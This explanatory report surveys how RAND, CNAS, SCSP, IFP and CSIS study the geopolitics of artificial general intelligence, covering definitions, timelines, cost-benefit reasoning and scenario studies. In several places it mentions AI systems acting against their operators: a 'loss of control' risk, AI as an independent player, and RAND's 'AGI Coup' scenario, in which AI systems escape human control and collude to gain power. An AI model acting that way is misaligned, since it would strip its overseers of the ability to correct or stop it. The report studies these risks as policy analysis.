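# National Security Think Tanks' Programs on the Geopolitics of AGI

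## The organizations and what they produce

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Most accounts still treat it as hypothetical, though several AI companies have said they intend to build it. A small group of American policy institutes now studies how AGI would affect the security of states and how governments should prepare. Five of them differ widely in how much they focus on AGI. The RAND Corporation runs a research center devoted to the geopolitics of AGI. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) divides the work among four of its programs. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) treats AGI as a contest with China that the United States has to win. The Institute for Progress (IFP) came to the topic from innovation policy, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) has no AGI program.

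None of the five has authority over policy. They publish reports, brief officials and, especially at RAND, run exercises in which people play through an invented crisis.

### Two definitions and what follows from them

METR is a research organization that measures what AI systems can do. Its briefing *AGI* gives the common definition as a hypothetical system that performs at or above human level "across the vast majority of cognitive tasks", and notes that definitions vary. It also traces an early definition to 1997 writing on international security, which covered systems usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence.

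*Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a report from RAND's European arm, defines AGI as systems that "match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work". CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) uses a similar but looser definition, systems that "can achieve human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks".

The CNAS and RAND Europe definitions can classify the same system differently. A system that writes code, translates, and summarizes intelligence reports as well as a trained person, but cannot run a project for six months or handle a difficult client, plausibly meets the CNAS definition. It fails the RAND Europe definition because it still cannot do a great deal of paid desk work. A government that uses the looser CNAS definition is planning for something that may already be here, and its main problem is to find out which uses yield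 any power. Under the stricter definition, it is planning for an economic upheaval, because a machine that can do most economically useful cognitive work affects wages, tax revenue and growth as soon as it is cheap enough to use.

The two reports appear to disagree about how much power AGI would bring. CNAS holds that building AGI would not automatically make a state geopolitically dominant, since the state would still have to apply it to valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives. Negele and colleagues write that AGI could fundamentally reshape the global distribution of power. The disagreement is partly about how the world works, since a capable system can still be too expensive or awkward to use. It also depends on how AGI is defined, because a system that has to pass a harder test to count as AGI would bring more power. Negele and colleagues think it plausible that AGI will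 emerge between 2030 and 2040 or even earlier, with substantial uncertainty, but that window applies only to AGI as they define it.

RAND also defines AGI in more than one way. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, who set up its AGI work, use "human-level or superhuman-level cognition across a wide variety of tasks" in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, which is close to CNAS's wording. *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), a RAND newsletter, describes AGI that "can perform any intellectual task humans can perform". "Most", "a wide variety" and "any" describe three different systems, and the last would presumably take longest to build. Some people at these institutes would rather drop the term. CNAS's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), a commentary first published elsewhere, praised the White House's AI Action Plan for leaving AGI out, arguing that the term is arbitrary and has no clear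 definition.

Much of the work avoids the question of dates through AGI contingency analysis, the study of what a government should do if AGI arrives, without necessarily predicting that it will. *Superpowers and AGI*, for example, makes no judgment about whether or when AGI will emerge. It assumes a world in which AGI is imminent or already exists and examines what Washington and Beijing would then face. Mitre and Predd take this approach because they accept AI that substitutes for or exceeds human capabilities as a technically credible possibility, and they think that assuming otherwise would leave the United States "intellectually bankrupt" if AGI arrived.

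That is an argument for insurance, and it seems right but incomplete. A study that assumes AGI can compare responses to it, but cannot establish how much a government should spend on them, because that depends on how likely AGI is. An expensive precaution may be sensible if the probability is one in two but foolish if it is one in fifty. Mitre and Predd are defending cheap preparations, such as thinking the problem through beforehand, which make sense almost regardless of the probability.

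### The five institutes

RAND is a nonprofit research institution that runs a graduate school and four federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which produce studies and analysis for their long-term government sponsors. The Department of Homeland Security sponsors one of the four, and the Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) sponsors the other three. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* is outside the FFRDCs, in a separate division called Global and Emerging Risks. RAND started its AGI work on its own initiative and pays for it from operating income and philanthropic gifts.

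Mitre and Predd launched the effort in December 2023 as the Geopolitics of AGI Initiative, and RAND still used that name in their February webinar, *The Geopolitics of AGI* (2026). By July 2026 it had become a center. RAND lists Predd as its director, and the associate director, Emma Borden, worked in the Pentagon's policy office from 2021 to 2025, according to her RAND biography. The center says it has run "hundreds" of simulations, called "Day After" AGI Games. Its papers include one on five hard national security problems that AGI poses and Predd, Baker and colleagues' *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (2026), which tries to turn a polarized argument into concrete strategies. The center and Perry World House, a university institute, jointly commissioned the essays in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Mitre and Predd call the center's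 Substack newsletter an experiment and a complement to the longer research, so a post there deserves less weight than a peer-reviewed RAND report.

Other parts of RAND also work on the subject. Negele, the first author of the RAND Europe report, and other contributors list their affiliation as the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology, a sister center that RAND formed by merging two older ones. Others came from the Centre for Future Generations, which shares the copyright. The report urges the President of the European Commission to order an "AGI Preparedness Report", ideally within six months. RAND says it does not advocate for specific policies or political outcomes, though that rule evidently allows recommendations as specific as this one.

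CNAS is a nonprofit think tank in Washington, and it has no AGI unit. The nearest thing is CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability*, a project that draws on its programs for technology, defense, the Indo-Pacific, and energy and economics, with money from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. In January 2026 the project listed eleven experts, starting with Paul Scharre, the institute's executive vice president. Only two of the eleven had the project's name in their titles, which suggests that the others give it part of their time. The project has five lines of work:

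- risks from advanced AI, from cyberattacks and biological weapons to loss of control, where a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it
- the governance of computing hardware
- the safety of military AI
- Chinese decisions about AI and stability
- the use of economic tools to shape how AI spreads

None of the five mentions AGI, but individual CNAS publications do. *Superpowers and AGI*, by Jacob Stokes, deputy director of the Indo-Pacific program, devotes a good part to whether China is pursuing AGI at all. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), by Egan, Michaels and Withers of the technology program, is about managing AI risks so as to strengthen American leadership. CNAS's work on AGI comes from several authors with different specialties rather than a single institutional position, and at least one of their colleagues thinks the whole topic is a distraction.

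SCSP grew out of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2019, the annual defense policy law. The commission worked from 2018 to 2021. Its executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, founded SCSP in October 2021 with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Schmidt is the chair, and Bajraktari is the president and chief executive. Bajraktari's *Written Statement* to a Senate forum on AI describes SCSP as "carrying forward the mission and work" of the commission, and also traces it to the Special Studies Project that Henry Kissinger and Nelson Rockefeller led in the late 1950s. SCSP kept the commission's purpose and some of its people, but it is a private nonprofit without a mandate from Congress. Of the more than 35 staff SCSP named in March 2025, at least ten, counting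 Bajraktari, had worked for the commission, including its chief of staff and its general counsel.

SCSP publishes national action plans for technologies such as advanced computing and energy, and memos to officials. Its main statement on AGI is the *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team* of January 2025, whose subject line refers to "Big Ideas" for ensuring that America wins. The memo treats AGI as a series of levels rather than a single threshold. It follows Morris and colleagues (2023), whose *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* grades AI systems by how well they perform and over how wide a range of tasks. On this view, the lower levels may already be here and the higher ones (SCSP mentions "virtuoso" AGI) are still to come, so planning should allow for a long progression in competition with a rival. This approach is workable, but the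 memo's forecast that the next level of AGI would arrive "this year" is weakly supported. Its footnote cites an essay by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which sells the technology, and an article by Bajraktari, the head of SCSP itself.

IFP is a nonprofit in Washington that calls itself "a non-partisan think tank focused on innovation policy" (IFP 2025). It is not a security institute, and emerging technology is one of its five fields, alongside the organization of science, skilled immigration, biotechnology and infrastructure. Its *Team* page lists 18 staff, five of them with technology titles, under Tim Fist as director of emerging technology policy. Fist is also an adjunct among the eleven experts on the CNAS project, so the two institutes are not entirely separate sources. Caleb Watney, who co-founded IFP in 2022 and was its co-chief executive, moved to Coefficient Giving in 2026. Besides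 publishing, IFP gives technical help to federal agencies and briefings on Capitol Hill, and it says it tries not to measure success by the number of papers it produces.

IFP's main contribution here is an August 2026 report on automated AI research, the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. The month before, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable general-purpose models, had signed a letter asking the US government to help develop the means to "pace" such automation. The report examines the letter's claims and proposes 23 preparatory measures. This is also contingency analysis, but its trigger is more practical because a company or a government can at least try to measure how much of its research is automated. IFP sensibly addresses the missing probability by trying to choose measures that would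 have some benefit even if automated research and its dangers prove unlikely.

Unlike the other organizations, CSIS, another Washington nonprofit, has no program dedicated to AGI. Its main unit for AI policy is the *Wadhwani AI Center*, which has worked since 2023 on the governance of AI, its geopolitics and its use in defense, including how the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies can "responsibly accelerate AI adoption". CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists three other programs related to AI: Economic Security and Technology, the Futures Lab, and the Strategic Technologies Program. CSIS does discuss AGI. A July 2025 podcast episode with Gregory C. Allen, who appears on the center's recordings more than anyone else, covered Congress's discussion of AGI, a Senate vote and some copyright rulings. The center's reports are mostly about AI that already exists, such as one from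 April 2026 on Russia's autonomous drones. Its research on export controls, the government limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking tools abroad, is also relevant to AGI, but would be worth doing even if AGI never came.

### The kinds of evidence

Researchers at these institutes have never had a system that everyone accepts as AGI to study, so they study substitutes. Their claims about AGI can be no more reliable than the substitutes they are based on.

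A scenario study can show how a given outcome might come about and what a planner has failed to consider. The July 2025 newsletter announced one such RAND project, with eight possible futures. A formal model, typically from game theory (the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose), can show which actions follow from stated goals and beliefs, and which assumption the conclusion depends on. Less formal reasoning about deterrence serves a similar purpose through analogy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), for example, draws on the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. A tabletop exercise, in which participants play officials responding to an invented crisis, can show what experienced people do under pressure and what information they find they lack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports on six runs of one such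 exercise. A survey can show what a defined group believes at a given moment and how much its members disagree. A measurement can show what existing systems do under test conditions and how quickly that is changing. One example is a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate.

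## When and why the programs began planning for early AGI

In late 2024, SCSP was already writing as though AGI might be a year or so away. RAND and CNAS have mostly declined to name a date but argue that the government should prepare anyway. Researchers at RAND Europe, however, reviewed existing forecasts and settled on a range of dates.

Much of Washington took longer to engage with the subject. A speaker in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk posted online by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, recalls hearing people call discussion of AGI an "info hazard", meaning that talking about it might hasten the danger. The speaker thinks this is why many officials overlook or discount early AGI. That is one person's recollection, and disbelief may be just as important a reason. Mitre and Predd note that few people a decade ago expected to see AGI in their lifetimes.

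### SCSP's early dates

On September 30, 2024, Ylli Bajraktari, the head of SCSP, published an essay in *Foreign Policy* called "The Artificial General Intelligence Presidency Is Coming". The title made AGI a matter for whoever won that November's election. He set out the technical case the same month with three colleagues. Maykish, Bajraktari and colleagues (2024), in *AGI Will Arrive in Three Ways*, describe three trends:

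- Large language models keep improving as companies build bigger ones.
- Newer techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning, memory and agents that complete tasks by themselves, improve and combine with one another.
- The technologies underneath (chips, data centers, networks, energy, eventually quantum computers) get better too.

They expect the three to merge, and they ask readers to imagine leaps within the next 12 to 18 months.

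This account of how AI improves has held up fairly well. The paper singled out OpenAI's o1, a model that spends extra computing time reasoning before it answers, and reasoning models have since become central to the field. But the three trends don't imply a date for AGI, since all of them could continue for decades without producing it. The paper also acknowledges that growth in model size may stall if energy, data or money runs short. Its only dates for AGI come from the heads of two AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI said it could arrive as soon as 2025. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested 2026 or 2027 but argued against fixating on a particular day.

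By January 2025 the claim had become a firm forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, SCSP's memo to the incoming Trump administration, predicted that the next level of AGI would arrive that year. Altman and Bajraktari were its only sources. Altman has a product to sell, but his view carries some weight because he sees models before the public does, and Negele and colleagues say that company leaders were comparatively accurate about past jumps in capability.

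The forecast is also hard to score. On the scale that SCSP borrowed from Morris and colleagues, ChatGPT already counts as "emerging" AGI. The next level, "competent" AGI, must match at least the median skilled adult over a wide range of mental tasks. Whether any model reached that level in 2025 depends a good deal on which tasks one picks. Negele and colleagues, who stopped collecting material that November, describe models that performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad and a model that could not reliably run a small vending machine business.

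SCSP's larger worry was China. Its memo cites two Beijing institutes that openly pursue AGI, and Chinese electricity generation of about 8,950 terawatt-hours in 2022, roughly twice the American figure. It also mentions Xi Jinping's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, but the footnote cites a 2017 national plan for AI in general. Rivalry with China is a reason to care who builds AGI first, but SCSP conflates that with the question of when AGI will arrive. Writing for CNAS, Jacob Stokes later examined Chinese intentions more closely and found that AGI was moving up Beijing's list of priorities but was not the guiding aim for Chinese AI developers that it is in Silicon Valley.

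### RAND plans without a date

In RAND's Senate testimony on March 25, 2025, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked what the government would do if "in the next few years" an AI company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent of human programmers. The question was hypothetical, and Mitre did not say that such an announcement was likely.

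He was blunter two months later, when an interviewer asked him how AI would most plausibly develop over the next five years. "To be honest, I don't know," he replied in RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025). Technologists had told him that a much more capable model might be close. He found that plausible and thought the consequences large enough to make planning prudent. He had in mind the five problems from his testimony: the sudden emergence of a decisive weapon, a broader shift in the balance of power, expert guidance for amateurs who want to build dangerous weapons, AI that acts as an independent player, and instability from the race itself.

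Mitre relies on much the same sources as SCSP, the people building the technology. But SCSP's argument depended on those people being right about the year AGI would arrive, while Mitre's requires only that AGI be a credible possibility, which is far easier for people with a stake in the technology to establish.

Writers can also easily slide from the modest claim to the stronger one. In September 2025, Perry World House introduced the essays it had commissioned with RAND with the words "As humanity approaches the technological capacity to develop artificial general intelligence". It took for granted that humanity was approaching that capacity, which Mitre had left open.

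### Believing AGI is near and assuming it for planning

Researchers can stipulate a starting condition for a study without forecasting that it will occur, just as someone who runs a fire drill stipulates a fire on the third floor without believing that there is one. A stipulation may be far-fetched or useless, but it is not a claim about the world, so events cannot prove it wrong as they can a forecast.

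Stokes's August 2026 report for CNAS assumes AGI without predicting it, and he calls his method "informed speculation". He says AI is progressing at a "steady pace", citing Stanford's AI Index of April 2025, which was sixteen months old when he published. Relying on a source that old would be a serious weakness in a forecast, but it matters little here because the report assumes AGI from the outset.

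In one of its exercises, RAND found that participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI. Although the organizers had supplied the crisis, participants still needed to know how fast it would unfold to decide what to recommend.

A simple calculation shows how probability enters. Suppose that AGI would cost an unprepared country $1 trillion, that a program of preparation would prevent 5 percent of the loss, and that the chance of AGI within the planning period is 10 percent. (All three numbers are invented.) The expected benefit of preparing is

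0.10 × 0.05 × $1,000 billion = $5 billion.

A program that costs $1 billion is worth having, and one that costs $20 billion is not. More generally, if *p* is the probability of AGI, *L* the loss, *r* the share of the loss that preparation prevents and *C* its cost, preparation pays when

*p* > *C* / (*r* × *L*).

The $1 billion program is worth its cost at any probability above 2 percent, and the $20 billion program only above 40 percent. So a 10 percent chance easily justifies staff, studies and exercises, but it may not justify rebuilding an industry.

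The example leaves out a lot. The 5 percent is probably the hardest number to know, since nobody has tested a preparation for AGI on the real thing. A 10 percent chance also means little without a date. If the danger is fifteen years away, a government might do better to wait, learn more and spend later, unless the preparation takes fifteen years. The formula also assumes that preparing doesn't change the probability or size of the loss, but Mitre warned in the RAND interview that a Manhattan Project-style effort to build AGI might spur China to race. A rich country could borrow and repay a trillion dollars, but some catastrophes can't be undone, and many people would pay well above the expected value to avoid one.

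### Doubters inside the institutes

The CNAS commentary *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (July 30, 2025) criticizes the kind of evidence that SCSP had used. It blames the AI labs' own communications for the sense that AGI is imminent, citing Amodei's prediction that entry-level jobs would soon shrink dramatically. It says these communications bring the labs more users, data and revenue. This is a good reason to discount what executives say, but it does not show that they are wrong, and it applies less to forecasters who have nothing to sell.

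Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy who sits on RAND's board, made a different objection that same month. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, the hosts summarize his view that it is a strategic error to rely on a future "messianic" AGI instead of the breakthroughs already available from "spiky" systems, which are excellent at some things and poor at others. He still expects AI to bring changes on the scale of the move from feudalism to capitalism, perhaps within a decade. His example is software security, where AI can automate both fixing flaws and exploiting them. Whoever does this first gains a "significant but perishable" advantage, even without AGI. This seems right, and RAND's AGI researchers would probably not dispute it. Mitre himself wanted military cyber operators to start experimenting with the newest models.

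On December 4, 2025, CNAS put forward a second commentary, The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence*. It starts from humility, saying that nobody knows how to define AGI, whether it is possible, or whether people could control it. But it argues that this uncertainty "does not absolve policymakers" from taking precautions against the worst outcomes. The July commentary also considered AGI ill-defined, but concluded that policy should move past it. The December commentary has the better argument about whether a vague danger still deserves attention, at least for precautions that cost little.

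Perry World House, RAND's partner on the essays, has also published an outside skeptic. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025) writes that the "white hot" excitement about AGI makes him suspicious and that definitions of it are "all over the map". His complaint about definitions is fair, since RAND itself has used several, but excitement alone is poor evidence either way.

### RAND Europe's estimate

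RAND Europe's December 2025 report is a much more thorough attempt to say when AGI might come. Negele and colleagues reviewed about 300 items between July and November 2025 to find out what forecasters expect and whether anything looks likely to stop progress before AGI. The core of the review covered only work in English.

The report's definition of AGI affects the answer. It describes four milestones that people associate with AGI, which AI might plausibly reach in this order: matching humans at AI research, at science more broadly, at cognitive work across the economy, and at all work, including physical labor. The report's own definition corresponds to the third.

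They rely on two earlier reviews for their forecasts. A 2025 synthesis by Todd compares the views of five groups. Company leaders said AGI could arrive in roughly two to five years. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave "high-level machine intelligence" about a 25 percent chance by the early 2030s and 50 percent by the 2040s. On Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, the median estimate in 2020 was that AGI was about fifty years away. By late 2024, the median estimate was 2031. Samotsvety, a group of expert forecasters, put the chance at about 25 percent by the late 2020s. "Superforecasters", people with unusually good prediction records, gave much later dates in a 2022 survey. Todd concludes that AGI in 3 to 15 years is a real possibility.

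The other review, which Wynroe wrote for the research organization Epoch AI in 2023, covers forecasts of "transformative AI", meaning AI with effects on the order of the industrial revolution. It separates forecasts based on an explicit model from those based on someone's overall judgment.

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's model, based on the computation in brains and evolution | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2050s |
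| All models, weighted by Epoch AI staff | 8% | 27% | 54% | 2080–2090 |
| All judgments, weighted by Epoch AI staff | 25% | 57% | 88% | mid-2040s |

The models and the judgments differ by about forty years at the median, which can be enough to change a policy decision. In the invented example above, a program that cost $8 billion would break even at 16 percent, so a government planning for 2030 would fund it if it trusted the judgments and refuse if it trusted the models. The judgments may reflect evidence that the models leave out, or they may reflect the mood at the time. All of these figures are from 2023 or earlier, so they don't account for any systems built since.

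The two reviews support each other less than they seem to. Both draw on Metaculus, Samotsvety and surveys of AI researchers, so some opinions count twice. The forecasters were also not all predicting the same event. The Metaculus question requires robotics, which Negele and colleagues' definition leaves out. A machine could also do most office work for some time before it caused anything like an industrial revolution.

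The second half of the argument concerns possible obstacles. AI improves with more training data, more computing power ("compute") and better algorithms. According to Negele and colleagues, the data for frontier models has grown 3.6-fold a year since 2020, and the compute about fivefold. Better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months, a gain of nearly threefold a year. Multiplying the gains in compute and algorithms gives roughly the fifteenfold yearly growth in "effective compute" that they report.

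Data looked like the nearest limit, because by late 2024 developers were already training on most of the high-quality text on the internet. They have partly overcome this limit with reinforcement learning. A model attempts many problems, software or another model checks the answers, and the first model learns from the difference between its good and bad attempts. This works best where a machine can check the answer, and the skill may not carry over to similar tasks. For example, an assistant that learned to file American taxes could struggle with European ones.

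Electricity is the tightest constraint on compute. According to one projection, AI data centers could need 68 gigawatts of capacity by 2027, slightly more than Poland's total capacity. Investors might also lose patience if revenue disappoints. Even so, experts cited in the report expect training runs about 1,000 times larger than the largest of 2025 before the decade ends.

Algorithmic progress is the hardest part to predict because researchers may run out of good ideas, or AI may start to supply them. One theoretical study estimates a 40 percent chance that automated AI research will produce three years of progress in four months. The report also extends METR's time-horizon trend, which would give models a 50 percent success rate on month-long software tasks by 2031.

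Negele and colleagues conclude that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, with a non-trivial chance of an earlier date, because they found no "single, robust bottleneck". This argument puts most of the burden of proof on skeptics. Failing to find an obstacle is weaker evidence than finding a route, and the missing ingredient could be an idea that nobody has had yet. The report acknowledges this, citing the International AI Safety Report's point that AGI may require several paradigm shifts, which could take much longer than past experience suggests. It also disclaims any view that AGI is likely on a particular timeline. The range is a judgment from the literature, used mainly to justify treating near-term AGI as a "working scenario" in the chapters that follow. That is a reasonable use of it, but a finance ministry could not use the range in the formula above because it has no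 probability attached.

The recommendation is correspondingly cautious, since it only asks for another study. Negele and colleagues want this AGI Preparedness Report to have the authority and urgency of the Draghi Report, Mario Draghi's 2024 study of European competitiveness. As Negele and colleagues describe it, the lead author would need technical credibility and the highest political standing, along with a small expert team and the freedom to reach independent conclusions. The author would present the result to the European Council, where the heads of the member governments meet. It would cover three questions:

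- how Europe can gain economically from AGI and remain sovereign
- how its institutions and societies can prepare for rapid change
- how it can strengthen international stability and shared prosperity

A six-month study by a small team would be worth its cost at almost any probability of early AGI. The Commission may also need the study because its president, Ursula von der Leyen, has cited a much earlier date than Negele and colleagues were willing to give. In a 2025 speech, she said that officials once thought AI would approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it "already next year".

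### The case for planning in 2026

RAND's 2026 work gives a reason to plan for AGI that doesn't depend on when it arrives. In their April paper, Frelinger and Mueller argue that a dangerous race is already under way because states expect the first to reach AGI to gain a lasting advantage over its rivals. In RAND's September podcast, *AGI Rideout* (2026), Mueller says that they are not wedded to a specific definition of AGI, and Frelinger explains that countries may misread one another because so much depends on "expectations for the future". Leaders who wrongly believe that a rival is about to win could still do something drastic. This is a firmer basis for planning than any forecast in the literature, because researchers can study what leaders believe today. However, the argument requires leaders on both sides to expect such an advantage, and Stokes's findings suggest that views in Beijing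 are mixed.

Stokes's own report was received more harshly. Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures* describes options for stopping a Chinese AGI effort that range from espionage to bombing data centers, which Stokes called the most dangerous. The article also quotes the website Futurism, which said AGI "remains a fantasy" and argued that fear of it could be used to justify preparations for war. Stokes actually recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene, which would cost little. The critics' worry is still reasonable, because once planners have written an option down, later officials may choose it without asking how likely its premise was.

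IFP's August 2026 report again responds to company insiders, this time employees who asked for help pacing automated AI research. These employees have a less obvious commercial motive for wanting the means to slow down than executives have for promising AGI soon. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a Noahpinion post that appears to summarize the report, presents the measures as "low-regret", which is also the reasoning behind the $1 billion program in the example.

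On September 21, 2026, less than four weeks after Stokes's report, CNAS published *The AGI Moment* by Paul Scharre. He begins with the trend in AI capabilities, which he says "continue to march toward human-level performance", though he grants that it is not yet clear what the age of AI means. This is a claim about the world, whereas Stokes had offered an assumption. The tone also differs sharply from a colleague's advice fourteen months earlier to stop obsessing. However, the trend does not establish when AI will reach human-level performance.

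Some forecasters now expect faster progress than RAND Europe's range allows for. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, an article in the trade publication Defense One, that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year because AI is speeding up research. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects much faster gains within a year or two for the same reason, and thinks these could soon lead to billions of AI agents that outdo the best humans at almost everything. Until 2026, Paul Christiano was head of safety at what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that tests frontier models. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he also argues for slowing down, so his forecast is hard to dismiss as salesmanship.

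The models in Epoch AI's review still imply a median AGI date in the 2080s, and the argument that AGI needs several new paradigms does not depend on how quickly current methods improve. Automated AI research would test that argument, since the AI might find the new paradigms itself. If Christiano is right about faster AI research but not about the agents, AGI as RAND Europe defines it might still not arrive until the 2030s. If he is right about both, it would probably arrive sooner. The range rules out little, because "or even earlier" covers that case too. On Christiano's timing, a six-month preparedness report would take up a quarter to a half of the time before the faster gains began.

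## Scenario studies of a world with AGI

Analysts use scenario studies to examine how a plan would fare in several possible futures. They pick a few important factors that nobody can predict, such as how many countries will manage to build AGI. They then write a short account of each combination of the factors' possible values, so two factors with two values each give four futures. Finally, they look for policies that would do tolerably well in most of these futures, since a policy that works in only one depends on that future occurring.

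Scenario studies do not produce probabilities. This makes them attractive for AGI, because a planner can use them without choosing between forecasts whose median dates are forty years apart.

RAND and CNAS have both published scenario studies of AGI. The RAND study describes eight worlds that might result from the effort to build it. The CNAS study traces the rivalry between the United States and China through four phases.

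### How RAND built its eight futures

*AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) examined how AI might make nations rise and fall. RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) took up the same question for AGI. It drew on assumption-based planning, a technique that RAND researchers set out in 1993. Planners list the assumptions that a plan depends on, work out which of them could fail, and choose "signposts", events that would give early warning of a failure. For example, a plan to stay ahead of China by withholding chips assumes that China can't make good ones itself, so a Chinese factory producing them in quantity would be a signpost.

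Pavel and colleagues assume that AGI is possible and transformative. They describe whole future worlds, rather than plans, and ask what would have to be true for each to come about.

The researchers began by reading the academic literature, which they found thin on theory, and added statements from industry, journalists and technologists. They then drafted scenarios, chosen for the size of their effects rather than their likelihood, because even a small chance of catastrophe can warrant a response. Finally, they tested and revised the drafts through 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, some of them former policymakers.

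The interviewers described several possible futures to each expert and asked which was most likely and which was preferable. In one, AGI under human control brings a scientific renaissance. In others, governments halt its development, AI takes over, one country or alliance dominates, or nonstate groups cause anarchy. The report summarizes the themes of the answers but doesn't include the number of experts who chose each future.

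Because the experts disliked treating the result as a simple win or loss for the United States, Pavel and colleagues settled on four outcomes instead of two. But they kept most of the draft futures in some form, including one, "The Corked Bottle", under its original name. People who react to a list tend to stay close to it, so the interviews support these particular eight futures less strongly than the number of conversations might suggest.

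One axis of the final grid is how centralized AGI development is, with a single leader at one end and many competing developers at the other. The second axis is the outcome. AGI may strengthen the United States, strengthen its adversaries or weaken both, or its development may stop.

| Future | Development | Outcome | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Several actors | Favors the US | Companies in the US, Europe, China and Japan build AGI, but the US and its allies adopt it faster and keep chips from their rivals |
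| 2. Cold War 2 | Several actors | Favors US adversaries | The US and China build roughly equal systems, and the US loses its clear economic and military edge |
| 3. The Wild Frontier | Several actors | Weakens both | AGI turns out to be cheap and spreads to companies, criminals and radicals, and states struggle to cope |
| 4. The Corked Bottle | Several actors | Development stops | An accident leads to a treaty restricting AGI, which the US and China both skirt |
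| 5. The New '90s | One leader | Favors the US | American companies build AGI in close partnership with their government, and everyone else trails by more than a year |
| 6. Authoritarian Advantage | One leader | Favors China | AGI suits surveillance and central control, while unemployment and disinformation weaken the US |
| 7. The AGI Coup | One leader | Weakens both | AI systems escape human control and work together to gain power |
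| 8. Mushroom Cloud Computing | One leader | Development stops | China fears that it is falling behind for good and takes drastic action, perhaps over Taiwan |

Only two of the eight futures, the democratic coalition and The New '90s, clearly favor the United States. Pavel and colleagues gave each outcome one column, which set the number of favorable futures at two before they wrote the scenarios, so the one-in-four share is not an estimate of how likely the United States is to do well.

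A more serious weakness of the grid is that one of its axes is already the outcome. In most scenario studies, both axes are causes, and the authors work out what each combination would lead to. Pavel and colleagues call centralization "perhaps the most crucial factor" in the development of AGI, but every outcome appears in both rows of their grid, so the grid gives no reason to think that centralization decides the outcome. Support for the claim comes from the interviewees, who regularly brought it up. They may well be right, but their opinion was an input to the scenarios rather than a result.

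Some of the stories also match their labels only loosely. Cold War 2 is in the column for futures that favor America's adversaries, but it describes rough parity. In The Corked Bottle, both great powers secretly keep working on AGI despite the treaty, though more slowly. The last story stops at the threat of war without explaining how AI development ends.

### Testing a policy against the futures

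Pavel and colleagues don't recommend specific policies based on each scenario's assumptions, but a reader can test a policy against the grid. Export controls are a good candidate because they appear in most of the scenarios.

Export controls help hold China back in both of the futures that favor the United States. In Cold War 2, the United States and China each try to deny the other what it needs, but both get AGI anyway. In The Wild Frontier, the controls fail outright because other producers learn to make the chips. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, they help cause the crisis, because losing access to advanced semiconductors is part of why China fears economic strangulation. Pavel and colleagues compare China's position to Japan's before Pearl Harbor. A government that relies on export controls therefore needs to know which of these worlds it is in and to have a plan for reassuring Beijing.

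Research into keeping AGI under control does better, because it would help to prevent The AGI Coup and the accident behind The Corked Bottle and would do no obvious harm in the other scenarios. Pavel and colleagues conclude that such work may be necessary however events unfold. They also describe investment in American AI leadership as a foundation "across multiple favorable scenarios", which is a much easier test to pass, since a policy of staying ahead is bound to look good in futures where staying ahead works. The more informative cases are those where it fails or provokes somebody.

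### Whether China is pursuing AGI

Several of these scenarios depend on how much the Chinese government wants AGI. If it mostly wants better factories and hospitals, it would have less reason to risk a war over an American lead.

In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, Stokes considers four interpretations of what is happening in China and concludes that the truth is probably a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. According to *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026), an account of his report in the Italian newspaper Il Quotidiano del Sud, AGI is not a formally defined national goal in China, but the fifteenth Five-Year Plan mentions exploring paths toward it, and some Chinese companies and institutions name it as a long-term aim.

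Chan (2026), a China scholar at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a study of China's industrial policy for AI, describes Beijing's discussion of AI as less abstract than Washington's and more concerned with economic uses. By 2030, Beijing wants AI to be a $100 billion industry and to add more than $1 trillion of value in other industries. These targets measure economic output, whereas a government that wanted AGI above everything else would presumably set a target for what its AI systems could do.

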